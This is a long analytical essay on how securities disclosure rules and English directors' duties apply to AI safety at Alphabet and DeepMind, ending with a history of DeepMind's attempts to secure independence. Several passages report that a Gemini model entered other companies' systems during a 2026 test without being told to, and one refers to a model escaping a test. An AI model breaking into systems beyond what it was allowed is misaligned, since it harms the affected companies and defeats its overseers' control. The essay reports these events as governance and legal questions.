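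A company must report certain events on a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, instead of waiting for its next quarterly report. The SEC's list of these events includes bankruptcies and the departure of a chief executive. It has no entry for a dangerous model or a failed safety test, but it does include material cybersecurity incidents. For those, the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, a decision it must make without unreasonable delay.

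The cybersecurity rule covers unauthorized events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If someone stole the weights of a Gemini model, Alphabet might have to report the theft within days. But when a Gemini model got into other companies' systems in May 2026, the rule was more relevant to those companies than to Alphabet. Any listed company among them would have had to consider filing an 8-K.

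### Probability and magnitude

The Supreme Court explained how to judge uncertain events in Basic v. Levinson (1988). Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger was announced missed the higher price. The Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on how probable it is and how much it would matter to the company. If p is the probability and M is the size of the effect on the company, a rough measure is

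p × M

The Court set no threshold for this product, and judges look at the whole situation. But the test helps explain why a serious safety problem might not be material to Alphabet.

Suppose Google DeepMind's safety team finds that a model has a 2 percent chance of enabling an attack that would do $500 billion of harm. If the attack happened, Alphabet would probably bear $10 billion of that harm, through damages it paid and business it lost.

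- Expected harm to the public: 0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion
- Expected loss to Alphabet: 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

A certain loss of $10 billion would very likely be material to Alphabet, but a 2 percent chance of one may well not be. The expected loss is $200 million, which Alphabet took in about every four hours in 2025, when its revenue was $402.8 billion. For a company that only built models and had $4 billion in revenue, the same expected loss would be 5 percent of a year's sales and much harder to leave out of its disclosures.

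Alphabet could still be wrong to treat the problem as immaterial. The attack might lead to a ban on its models, or show investors that managers had lost control of an important product. SEC staff also warned companies in 1999 guidance not to rely on percentages alone, since even a small misstatement can be material if it conceals something illegal.

The SEC said in 1989 that the Basic test does not apply to management's discussion, because managers must first ask whether an event is reasonably likely to happen. A catastrophe with a 2 percent chance would usually fall below that threshold, however severe it might be.

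Alphabet's share price gives some idea of what its investors care about. The shares did not react in September when Google confirmed the intrusions (Holloway, 2026, *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved*). The next month, they fell about 13 percent in a day, erasing some $500 billion in market value (ynet, *כחצי טריליון דולר נמחקו משווי החברה*). Alphabet had just reported lower profit than analysts expected, slower advertising growth and quarterly capital spending of $51.4 billion, more than double the year before (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*).

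### When silence is legal

The main securities fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements about material facts. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes what the company did say misleading.

In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company's silence about a threat to its business. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored fuel oil, and its reports did not discuss a new international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel that threatened demand for one of its main products. Its shares fell about 41 percent in 2018 after it revealed that it had lost storage business. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that the silence was fraud because the rules for management's discussion required Macquarie to mention the threat.

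The Court unanimously disagreed. Pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that Moab relied on, even if another rule required the company to speak, but a half-truth can. The Court compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

The SEC can still act when a company leaves out something it had to disclose. Some investors who buy newly issued shares can also sue, without having to prove fraud, because a separate statute makes a company liable for omitting required facts from the registration statement for a share sale. This matters for Alphabet, which IBTimes UK reports raised $12.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by selling new shares on the open market. But buyers have to show that their shares came from the registered sale, which is very difficult when those shares are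 mixed with billions of older ones.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers see private profile data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators' attention and invite comparison with the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Google fixed the bug but did not disclose it. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet referred investors to its existing warnings about security problems and said its risk factors had not materially changed.

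The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October, and Alphabet's shares fell. Rhode Island, an Alphabet investor, led a shareholder lawsuit. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the claims over the two quarterly reports to proceed, reasoning that a warning about a possible problem can mislead investors if the problem has already occurred. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, less than a third of its average daily revenue in 2025.

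Facebook's investors made a similar argument about its annual report for 2016. The report warned that outsiders might misuse people's data, although Facebook had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook replied that the warning was about the future and that the misuse had not yet hurt its business. The Ninth Circuit rejected this defense two to one in 2023. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point because he read the warning as being about harm to Facebook's business, which had not happened yet.

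The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands. It binds federal courts in California, where Alphabet and Meta have their headquarters, and in Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have theirs. Facebook had already paid $100 million in 2019 to settle a separate SEC case over the same warning.

These rulings let investors' claims go forward but did not find either company liable. To win, investors must also show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

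### What the annual reports warn about

The main AI warning in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 covers harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination, copyright, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. Alphabet adds that "unintended consequences, uses, or customization" of its AI could harm human rights, privacy or employment. The warning does not mention models that could help someone build a weapon or that might act outside their developers' control.

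The warning in Alphabet's 2025 report is almost the same as the one in its *Form 10-K* for 2024. Alphabet added the protection of minors, replaced "AI-related efforts" with "AI-enabled products and services", and moved the warning to the top of its industry risks. Elsewhere in the 2025 report, Alphabet says it is developing "frontier generative AI models", but the risk it describes there is that competitors will build better or cheaper ones.

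Alphabet is more specific about AI risk when it writes for readers other than investors. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes research into emerging risks from robotics and from agentic AI, which can take actions on a user's behalf, but Alphabet's AI warning to investors mentions neither.

| Parent and report | Misuse of its AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Unintended uses, without examples | Only "unintended consequences" |
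| Meta, 2024 | Improper use of models it releases, including for cyberattacks | Little control over how other people use released models |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2024 | Unintended use by customers and partners | Incidents that harm society because of poor development or deployment |
| Amazon, 2024 | Apparently no separate AI warning | Apparently no separate AI warning |

All of these reports predate the 2026 intrusions. Meta was the most direct about misuse, probably because anyone could download its Llama models and Meta could not take them back. Microsoft came closest to describing an accident caused by its own carelessness. None of the companies' AI warnings specifically covered a model breaking into someone else's computers without being told to.

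Microsoft and Alphabet both began the headings of their warnings with "Issues in the development and use of AI". Both also warned that some uses of AI raise ethical issues and could have broad effects on society. Companies often copy language that has worked for others, but investors will learn little from it about whether Google's models are riskier than Microsoft's.

### Did investors hear about the intrusions?

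Alphabet's first quarterly report after the May test, its *Form 10-Q* (2026) signed on July 22, did not add the intrusions to its risk factors. The changes it listed concerned the costs of Alphabet's investments, its access to capital, privacy law and its own stock. The privacy warning covered AI tools that accidentally reveal personal or confidential information. Alphabet did not change its main AI warning.

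The intrusions were public by the time Alphabet released its third-quarter report in October. Bloomberg's analysis of that report, as described in Novinky's *Výsledky Alphabet odhalily rizika spojená s investicemi do AI* (2026), was about the financial risks of AI. Alphabet had over $1 trillion in commitments for purchases, leases and other obligations. Its contingent liabilities, which it will have to pay only if certain events occur, had risen by $23 billion in three months to about $98.5 billion. Neither Alphabet nor Meta appears to have announced its model's intrusion through a securities filing.

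The July report resembles the ones that got Alphabet into trouble in 2018. The existing AI warning is almost entirely about what "may" or "could" happen. If Google already knew in July that a model had entered three companies' systems, a shareholder could argue that listing other changes implied nothing important had happened in AI safety.

Alphabet would have a better defense than it did in 2018. The Google+ bug exposed users' data for years, at a time when privacy scandals were already hurting Facebook, and the internal memo suggested that Google kept quiet to avoid scrutiny. No similar memo about the intrusions has become public. Alphabet could also point out that its shares did not fall when Google confirmed the intrusions, so shareholders would struggle to prove a loss. They would have a much stronger case if another intrusion cost Google a large customer or led a government to restrict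 Gemini.

### Exaggerating what AI can do

The same fraud rules apply when a company makes its AI sound better than it is. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. Apple shareholders sued the company in 2025, alleging that it had overstated how soon its Siri assistant would get new AI features. No court appears to have found any of the four parent companies liable for overstating its AI.

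Courts usually dismiss suits over vague boasts, such as a promise to build AI responsibly, because reasonable investors don't rely on them. A claim that a model passed a particular safety test is more specific, and a company that published it while hiding a failed test could be liable for a half-truth. Alphabet states in its reports that its websites are not part of them, but Rule 10b-5 can still apply to a misleading blog post if it affects investors.

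### Does disclosure make companies more careful?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that managers behave better when they have to explain themselves. Some of this effect comes before anything is published, because executives must certify that important information reaches them in time to decide whether to disclose it, so someone has to ask the AI unit what has gone wrong. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, including that it had no proper system for collecting employees' complaints of misconduct and assessing them for disclosure. The SEC could make a similar argument about a company whose lawyers never hear about safety incidents.

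*Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared American companies' reports from one year to the next and found that companies that changed their wording a lot tended to have worse share returns afterwards. Changes to risk factors predicted returns especially well. Investors mostly failed to notice the changes at first, which suggests that few read the reports closely.

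Critics reply that risk factors mainly protect the company. Federal law shields many forecasts from lawsuits if the company gives investors a meaningful warning of what could make those forecasts wrong, so lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of. SEC chair Paul Atkins said commissioners expected perhaps two or three pages when they extended the risk-factor requirement in 2005, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms*. The risk factors in Meta's *Form 10-K* (2025) take up about 35 pages.

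The Ninth Circuit's rulings may encourage more boilerplate. A company can avoid presenting a risk as hypothetical by adding that similar problems have happened before. In its 2024 report, Alphabet said of security failures that "such incidents have occurred in the past and may continue to occur". That is accurate, but investors can't tell from it whether Alphabet had one trivial incident or a dozen serious ones.

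Critics who say disclosure rules do little for AI safety are mostly right. The rules do give companies a good reason not to lie about a model, and they create records that investigators can use later. But a parent company can fully comply and still release a dangerous model if the danger is immaterial to investors or the warning is broad enough.

### What the SEC plans to change

The SEC proposed several changes to disclosure in 2026, and the law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027 (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026). One proposal would let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one semiannual report. Investors in companies that switched would get fewer updates and have fewer statements to sue over. The surviving claims against Alphabet over Google+, for example, depended on its quarterly reports.

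Another proposal would reduce disclosure requirements for companies worth less than $2 billion, so it would not help any of the four parents. In September the SEC also proposed to abolish the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot. Without it, investors could find it much harder to force a vote on AI reports like those they have requested from Alphabet and Meta.

By late November, the SEC had not proposed its changes to risk disclosure (Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure*, 2026). The law firm Hunton expects the changes may cover risk factors, lawsuits and cybersecurity (Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*). In February, SEC Chairman Atkins and a senior SEC official suggested a standard list of baseline risks or some protection from liability (Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure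 Reform Priorities*, 2026).

A standard list of risks could make reports more useful if companies then wrote only about their own dangers, such as a model that had escaped a test. Protection from liability could make reports less useful. If it covered warnings like those Alphabet and Facebook gave, a company that knew about an intrusion could keep describing it as a possibility, with much less fear of a lawsuit.

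## What do the directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited owe, and to whom?

The directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited, the English company behind Google DeepMind's London laboratory, owe their duties to that company. They must promote its success for the benefit of its only shareholder, another Alphabet company. They must also consider the community, but nobody in the community can sue them if they don't. If Alphabet told them to hand over a model they thought unsafe, they could refuse, and Alphabet could then replace them.

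### Who sits on the board

Companies House listed two directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited in November 2025. Kenneth Yi, an American attorney who gives Google's California headquarters as his address, has been a director since January 24, 2014. Valentine Bohan, an Irish business executive with an address at Google's Dublin offices, joined the board in December 2022. Bohan was still signing for the company in July 2026, when he approved its report on how quickly it pays suppliers (DeepMind, 2026).

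Yi joined the board on January 24, 2014, as Google was buying the company. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, resigned as directors that day. So did three others, including Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor known for funding work on AI safety. Judging by the occupations on the register, nobody who has joined the board since then is an AI researcher.

In 2026 Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist and moved from running Google DeepMind to chairing it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Pichai, according to Insider.gr's *Google*, citing the *Financial Times*. By November, Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) was calling Kavukcuoglu the DeepMind chief.

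English law treats anyone who acts as a director as one, whatever their title. If Hassabis or Kavukcuoglu started making decisions that belong to the English company's board, he would owe the same duties as Yi and Bohan. Hassabis does not become a director of that company just by chairing Google DeepMind, and managing the research isn't enough to make either man a director.

### A company with one share

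DeepMind Technologies reported turnover of £1,325 million and a profit of £174 million for 2024. The fees that other Alphabet companies pay for its research include a profit margin, so its profit depends largely on what Alphabet companies agree to pay each other.

Those companies charged DeepMind Technologies £1,012 million in 2024 for staff and related costs, about nine tenths of its administrative expenses. The directors list three principal risks to the business, none of which is a model harming people: competition, changing laws, and a failure by those companies to attract and keep talent.

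The company owns very little that anyone could use to build or withhold a model. Its physical assets, all furniture and fixtures, were worth £176,000 at the end of 2024. Money owed by other Alphabet companies made up about two thirds of its £687 million in total assets. DeepMind Holdings owns its only issued share.

### The seven duties

The Companies Act 2006 sets out directors' general duties in sections 171 to 177. Directors owe these duties to the company, so a shareholder, an employee or a member of the public does not normally have a claim of their own for a breach.

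| Section | What a director must do | How it applies at DeepMind Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 171 | Follow the company's constitution and use powers for their proper purpose | The only shareholder can rewrite the constitution |
| 172 | Promote the company's success for the benefit of its members | The only member is DeepMind Holdings |
| 173 | Exercise independent judgment | Directors may follow group policy if they decide for themselves to do so |
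| 174 | Use reasonable care, skill and diligence | Yi must use the skill of a lawyer, but he need not be an AI expert |
| 175 | Avoid conflicts of interest | The company can permit directors to hold other jobs in the group |
| 176 | Refuse benefits from third parties | Pay from Google is allowed, because group companies are not third parties |
| 177 | Declare an interest in a proposed deal with the company | A director would have to disclose a stake in a supplier, for example |

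Under section 174, a director must show the skill reasonably expected of a person in that job and use any extra knowledge she has. If Hassabis or Legg had stayed on the board, they would have had to use what they know about AI. A lawyer and a business executive do not have to show as much technical judgment.

English law is stricter than Delaware's about directors' carelessness. Section 232 of the Act voids the kind of exculpation clause that Delaware allows. DeepMind Technologies indemnifies its directors against some claims by outsiders, and Alphabet insures them, but these protections matter little unless somebody is willing to sue.

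### What counts as success?

Section 172 is the duty most relevant to safety. A director must act in the way she honestly thinks most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. In doing so she must have regard to six matters, among others:

- the likely long-term consequences of a decision
- the interests of the company's employees
- relationships with suppliers, customers and others
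- the effect of the company's operations on the community and the environment
- a reputation for high standards of business conduct
- fairness between members

Directors should consider these matters when making a decision, but the goal remains the members' benefit. UK law here is close to Delaware's, although only the UK statute mentions the public. A director still can't put the public's safety ahead of the company's success unless the company's constitution gives the company that purpose.

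Courts leave directors to weigh competing considerations. ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, tried to sue Shell's directors in 2023 over their climate strategy, relying partly on section 172. The High Court refused permission. The judge thought directors of a large company have to balance many considerations, and that a court is badly placed to do it for them.

Two of the six matters barely apply to DeepMind Technologies. The company has no employees, so its directors need not consider the researchers as employees, although they would be foolish to ignore people on whom the business depends. The company also has only one member, so it cannot treat one member unfairly compared with another.

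A single shareholder also makes "success" easier to define. Directors of a company with many owners have to work out what would benefit all of them, whereas DeepMind Holdings can tell its subsidiary's directors what it wants. If it prefers a faster release to a higher profit at the subsidiary, the directors have good reason to treat the faster release as success.

### May the directors just follow Alphabet?

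Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. A director appointed by a parent company may consider the parent's wishes, but she must decide for herself whether following them is good for the subsidiary. The section makes an exception for contracts that limit the board's future choices. If DeepMind Technologies has agreed to give Google the results of its research, as a research contractor normally would, its directors can honor that agreement without breaching section 173.

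Directors of group companies often consider the group's interests but not those of their own company. The courts dealt with this in Charterbridge v Lloyds Bank, reported in 1970. Castleford, a property company, had mortgaged its land to secure the debts of another company in its group. Its directors had considered only what was good for the group, and a buyer of the land argued that this made the mortgage invalid.

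The judge asked whether an intelligent and honest person in the directors' position could reasonably have believed that the mortgage benefited Castleford itself. He upheld the mortgage because Castleford depended on the other company and would have suffered badly if that company had collapsed.

The directors of DeepMind Technologies would pass this test for almost anything Alphabet wanted. The company depends on the group for its income and staff, and relies on the group's written promise of financial support. An honest director could easily believe that keeping Google satisfied benefits the company.

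If the directors breached their duties, their shareholder could ratify the breach under section 239. Shareholders can also approve a decision in advance, which usually prevents the company from bringing a claim over it later. The Court of Appeal applied this rule in 1983 to a gas shipping company owned by three oil companies. The shipping company's liquidator claimed that its directors had made negligent decisions, but the court rejected the claim because the shareholders had approved those decisions while the company was solvent.

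### When creditors come first

The shareholder's approval is no longer effective once a company is close to insolvency, because the directors are then risking its creditors' money. In the leading case, BTI v Sequana (2022), a British paper company had paid a €135 million dividend to its parent, Sequana, in 2009. The paper company was solvent, but it might have to pay a large and uncertain sum to clean up a polluted American river. It went into insolvency proceedings almost ten years later.

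The Supreme Court held that the directors had no duty to consider creditors' interests when they paid the dividend, because a real risk of insolvency at some later date was not enough to trigger one. Broadly, the duty arises when a company is insolvent or on the edge of it, or when insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Creditors' interests then carry more weight as the company's position gets worse.

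At the end of 2024 DeepMind Technologies had net assets of £556 million and Google LLC's assurance of support, so its directors were far from this point. A catastrophe could bring them to it, since people with claims for compensation are creditors too. But Sequana gives those people little protection beforehand, because a model with a 1 percent chance of bankrupting the company creates a risk of insolvency without making it probable.

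### Who could sue the directors?

The company could sue its directors for breach of duty, but the directors control that decision until the shareholder replaces them. A liquidator could sue if the company failed. Otherwise, a shareholder can bring a derivative claim with a court's permission. ClientEarth was able to seek that permission against Shell's directors by buying shares in Shell. An outside group cannot do the same with DeepMind Technologies, because the company has only one share and it is not for sale.

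Alphabet's shareholders are not members of DeepMind Technologies, but English judges have sometimes allowed a shareholder in a parent company to sue on a subsidiary's behalf. The clearest example is the 2013 case Fort Gilkicker, where the alleged wrongdoer controlled half of the parent and could block a claim. An Alphabet shareholder would have to show something similar about Alphabet, which would be very hard if Alphabet's board had wanted the decision being challenged and thought it good for Alphabet.

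The British government can also investigate a company and ask a court to ban an unfit director from running companies for up to fifteen years, even if the company is solvent. A ban would not compensate anyone, and releasing a risky model on the shareholder's instructions would be an unusual reason for one.

### Could Alphabet itself be responsible?

English law calls someone a shadow director if a company's directors habitually act on that person's instructions. Shadow directors can owe the general duties too. On its face this describes Alphabet or Google LLC fairly well, but under section 251 a parent company does not become a shadow director, for the purposes of the general duties, merely because its subsidiary's directors habitually follow its instructions.

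The exception covers only companies, so an Alphabet executive who habitually instructed Yi and Bohan could in theory be a shadow director. It also doesn't apply to the insolvency rules on wrongful trading, under which a court can make directors and shadow directors contribute to a failed company's debts.

People injured by a model would do better to sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on who counts as a director. In Vedanta v Lungowe (2019), the Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers sue Vedanta, a British company, in England over their claim that its Zambian subsidiary's copper mine had poisoned their water. The court reasoned that a parent company owes no duty of care just because it owns a subsidiary, but may owe one if it takes over, supervises or advises on the activity that caused the harm. Vedanta's published reports had described environmental standards for the whole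 group and how the parent enforced them.

Okpabi v Shell (2021) confirmed this approach for Nigerian communities suing over oil spills from a Shell subsidiary's pipelines. In both cases the Court decided only that the claimants had an arguable case, and did not find either parent liable.

If a model under test in London broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue DeepMind Technologies. It could also argue that Google had supervised the company's safety work closely enough to owe a duty itself. Google's published safety policies would be useful evidence because, under Vedanta, a parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries may owe a duty even if it doesn't do so.

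If Google had released the model in a product, the hospital could sue Google directly for releasing it. The Vedanta argument is more useful for accidents during research, before any product exists.

### What the directors publish about section 172

Large British companies must publish a statement each year on how their directors have considered the six matters in section 172. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* for 2024 is one page long. The directors state that they acted in good faith and had regard to all six matters, but they give no example of a decision that any of the six affected.

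Under "Reputation, community, and environment", the directors describe the company's research services and its mission to build AI responsibly, using the same words that open their review of the business. They add that the company takes part in Alphabet's community and environmental initiatives. They do not mention safety testing, misuse or any model. DeepMind's 2023 statement begins with the same sentences.

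Much of the wording is Alphabet's standard text. Google UK provides marketing as well as research services, yet its *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* has the same headings and many of the same sentences. Google UK's directors also claim to have considered employees' interests, which DeepMind's directors leave out because their company has no employees.

At Google UK, managers share relevant information with the company's directors and, "as appropriate, the Alphabet board". At DeepMind, managers give it "to the Alphabet board and that information is shared with the Company's directors". Read literally, this means that DeepMind's directors, who are legally responsible for the company, get the information secondhand. This could be loose drafting, since Alphabet's board is unlikely to hear about the London company's suppliers before Bohan does. But the information includes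 research collaborations, and it would make sense for Alphabet's board to hear news about the AI laboratory first.

Google UK says its board consists of a financial controller and a legal director. DeepMind's board of an attorney and a business executive looks much the same, so Alphabet seems to staff it like an ordinary subsidiary's board.

DeepMind's annual report does not describe how its board works. A company must include such a description only if it has more than 2,000 employees, or both turnover above £200 million and assets above £2 billion. DeepMind Technologies has no employees and its assets are below the threshold, so the requirement does not apply, even though its turnover is more than six times the £200 million threshold.

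### Delaware's rule for wholly owned subsidiaries

Delaware law is more direct about whom a subsidiary's directors serve. In 1986 Panhandle Eastern, a gas pipeline company, was about to distribute the shares of its subsidiary Anadarko to Panhandle's shareholders when Anadarko's board agreed to change some contracts in Panhandle's favor. After becoming independent, Anadarko sued, arguing that its former directors should have protected its future shareholders.

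In Anadarko v. Panhandle (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. Anadarko's directors therefore owed no fiduciary duties to its prospective shareholders until they received their shares.

An English director in the same position would have to consider the subsidiary's own interests. While the company is solvent, this difference may have little effect, because the parent can approve whatever it likes. But it gives an English director a legal basis for asking questions before she agrees. In Delaware, harm to the subsidiary is a weak objection if the decision benefits the parent.

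### Alphabet asks for an unsafe model

Suppose researchers in London have built a model that Yi and Bohan believe is unsafe, and Alphabet tells them to hand it over to Google for release.

The directors might never get the chance to object to a handover of the model. They leave operational decisions to managers, and the researchers work for other Alphabet companies. A Google executive could ask the researchers for the model directly. Since DeepMind Technologies owns no computers of any value, the model is presumably on Google's machines already. The directors can obstruct the handover only if they hear about it in time and the people who control the files listen to them.

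Suppose the directors do hear in time, and think the model has a 1 percent chance of causing £50 billion of harm. They also think the resulting claims would bankrupt the company. Its shareholder would then lose the £556 million of net assets and perhaps £2 billion of future profits.

- Expected harm to the public: 0.01 × £50 billion = £500 million
- Expected loss to the company's shareholder: 0.01 × £2.556 billion = about £26 million

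If refusing cost the company even one year's profit, at the 2024 level of £174 million, the refusal would cost the shareholder nearly seven times as much as the risk. Directors who accepted these figures could believe both that the model was too dangerous to release and that handing it over was best for the company. Section 172 would then point toward handing it over. (Alphabet might lose far more than its London subsidiary is worth. Directors of a Delaware subsidiary would have to count that loss, and English directors could reasonably raise it with Alphabet.)

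Obeying is the safest choice for the directors personally. The company depends on Google, so the decision would probably pass the Charterbridge test, and the shareholder could approve it in writing beforehand. Nobody else could sue them for breach of duty. The shareholder's approval would not protect them if the handover was a crime or the company was already close to insolvency.

Directors who object to an instruction on safety grounds could request the test results, propose safeguards and put their objections in the minutes. They could also insist that DeepMind Holdings give the instruction through a formal resolution. Under the standard articles for private companies, shareholders can order directors to take a particular step by a three-quarters vote, which a sole shareholder can always pass. A resolution would protect the directors, but it would also record that someone at Alphabet had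 overruled a safety objection. This might make an executive hesitate, and an injured person's lawyers could later ask for the document.

The directors may refuse to hand over the model if they honestly believe that handing it over would hurt the company, for example because they expect lawsuits or think the researchers would leave. A court would ask whether they really believed this, but would be reluctant to judge whether they were right. If they refused only to protect the public, and thought refusing would hurt the company, they would be in breach of their duty and the company could sue them for its losses.

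Alphabet would hardly need to sue, because DeepMind Holdings can remove a director by majority vote, although the Act requires 28 days' notice and lets the director argue her case at the meeting. Articles often allow a parent to remove a director immediately by written notice. DeepMind Holdings could also appoint three more directors to outvote the original two. Companies House lists Yi as an officer of DeepMind Holdings as well, so Alphabet might have to replace him there first. The process could take from an afternoon to about a month.

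The directors could resign. The public register would show the date but not the reason. They would still owe the company confidentiality, and their successors could hand over the model the same day.

A director who gave confidential safety findings to a regulator or a journalist would need the protection of a whistleblowing law. Yi's address is in California and Bohan's is in Dublin, so they would first have to work out which country's law applied to them.

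A refusal or resignation would therefore delay a release briefly at most. The delay could matter if it gave Pichai or Alphabet's board time to reconsider, because they can stop a release without losing their jobs. It would achieve very little if the chief executive already knew the risk and had decided to accept it.

### Could the company's articles protect safety?

English law allows a company to put another purpose ahead of its members' benefit. Under section 172(2), directors must also pursue any other purpose the company has. If the articles of DeepMind Technologies made building AI responsibly for humanity's benefit one of its purposes, Yi and Bohan could refuse to hand over an unsafe model for the public's sake without breaching their duty.

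But DeepMind Holdings could delete the clause by passing a resolution. The Act lets companies entrench parts of their articles, so that changing them takes more than the usual three-quarters vote, but entrenchment never prevents a change that all the members agree on, and DeepMind Holdings is the only member.

To make the clause last, Alphabet would have to give a share to someone it doesn't control, such as a charity or a group of trustees, along with a right to veto changes. As a member, the new shareholder could also ask a court for permission to sue the directors. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014 and later discussed giving it more independence, but at the end of 2024 DeepMind still had only one shareholder.

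## Why did DeepMind's attempts to secure independence fail?

DeepMind's founders sold the whole company to Google in 2014 without first securing its independence in an easily enforceable form. After that, they needed Google's consent for any change to DeepMind's governance, and they depended on Google for money and computers. Google negotiated with them for years, then called off the talks in 2021. English law offers ways to bind an owner to a subsidiary's mission, but the effective ones require the owner to give an outsider a power that the owner can't take back.

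### The ethics board

Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017). The public learned about the board only through a leak to The Information, a technology site.

Jaan Tallinn, the investor who left DeepMind's board when Google bought the company, told the newspaper that Google's offer wasn't the best financially. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral" board, though he hadn't known the details of the negotiations. In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby confirms that Facebook offered more. He writes that Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google's computing power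 probably mattered at least as much to Hassabis as the ethics board. Suleyman was the founder who pushed hardest for the board.

The board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it, heard its plans there, as did Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. That December Musk helped launch a rival laboratory, OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him. A company director would have had a legal duty to avoid such a conflict of interest, but an advisory board member normally has no such duty without signing an agreement that creates one.

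The board does not appear to have met again in that form. But in January 2016 Hassabis told reporters that it was "progressing very well". He called it "an internal board" and said its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later a DeepMind spokesperson spoke of the need to bring in independent experts from outside AI. DeepMind never disclosed the members' names.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent AI, defended this silence. He told the Guardian that because the board was meant for long-term issues, it was more important to do it well than quickly. That was a fair point about speed, but the secrecy also meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether the board was being careful or had stopped working.

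### Project Mario

In 2015, Google reorganized under a new parent company, Alphabet, which also owned separate companies for projects such as medical research. DeepMind's founders proposed that DeepMind become one of these companies. Google's managers would no longer have overseen DeepMind, but Alphabet would still have owned all of it.

The founders went further in their next plan, code-named Project Mario, which would have turned DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company". Its legal form would have been a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares and is used by many British charities. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either would need the votes of two outside members to win.

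The founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Tallinn had made a similar argument in public, warning that giving control to the highest bidder was unlikely to produce "the best world we can imagine". He gave an arms race in autonomous weapons as an example.

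The founders looked for outside funding to strengthen their position. They couldn't use it to buy DeepMind unless Google agreed to sell, so their leverage was the threat to leave with their researchers and start again elsewhere. Google would have kept the company, its code and its patents, but lost many of the people who knew how to use them. The threat was serious, but the founders could carry it out only by abandoning the laboratory they were trying to protect.

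Independence would also have required a great deal of money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019. An endowment that could safely spend 4 percent of its value each year would have needed about £12 billion to cover that loss indefinitely, and training frontier models has become much more expensive since then.

### Why Google said no

Google has said little in public about its reasons, but the financial one is fairly obvious. It had bought DeepMind outright and was covering its losses. In 2019 another company in the group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Under the founders' plan, Google would have kept paying for research while others decided how anyone could use it.

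DeepMind's work was also becoming useful to the rest of Google. Its systems had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centers and improved the voice of Google's assistant. If DeepMind could refuse to share a breakthrough, Google would have had to duplicate the research or risk losing to competitors. Google could also reasonably have asked why three founders and a few outsiders they chose should have the final say over such an important technology. They were unelected too, and the SpaceX meeting had given little reason to rely on prominent outsiders.

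Mallaby describes tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017. In his account, Page and Brin had a better sense of where AI was heading but were no longer active enough in the company to offset Pichai's focus on the nearer term. Their votes let them replace any Alphabet director who opposed DeepMind's independence, but they evidently did not use that power. In December 2019 Page handed the job of Alphabet chief executive to Pichai. At about the same time, Suleyman, the founder most determined to secure outside oversight, left DeepMind for a policy job at Google.

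In late April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. He said an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. If Tallinn was right that Google had promised a neutral board in 2014, this was a large retreat from that promise. Two years later Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, which made separation even harder.

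### The reviewers at DeepMind Health

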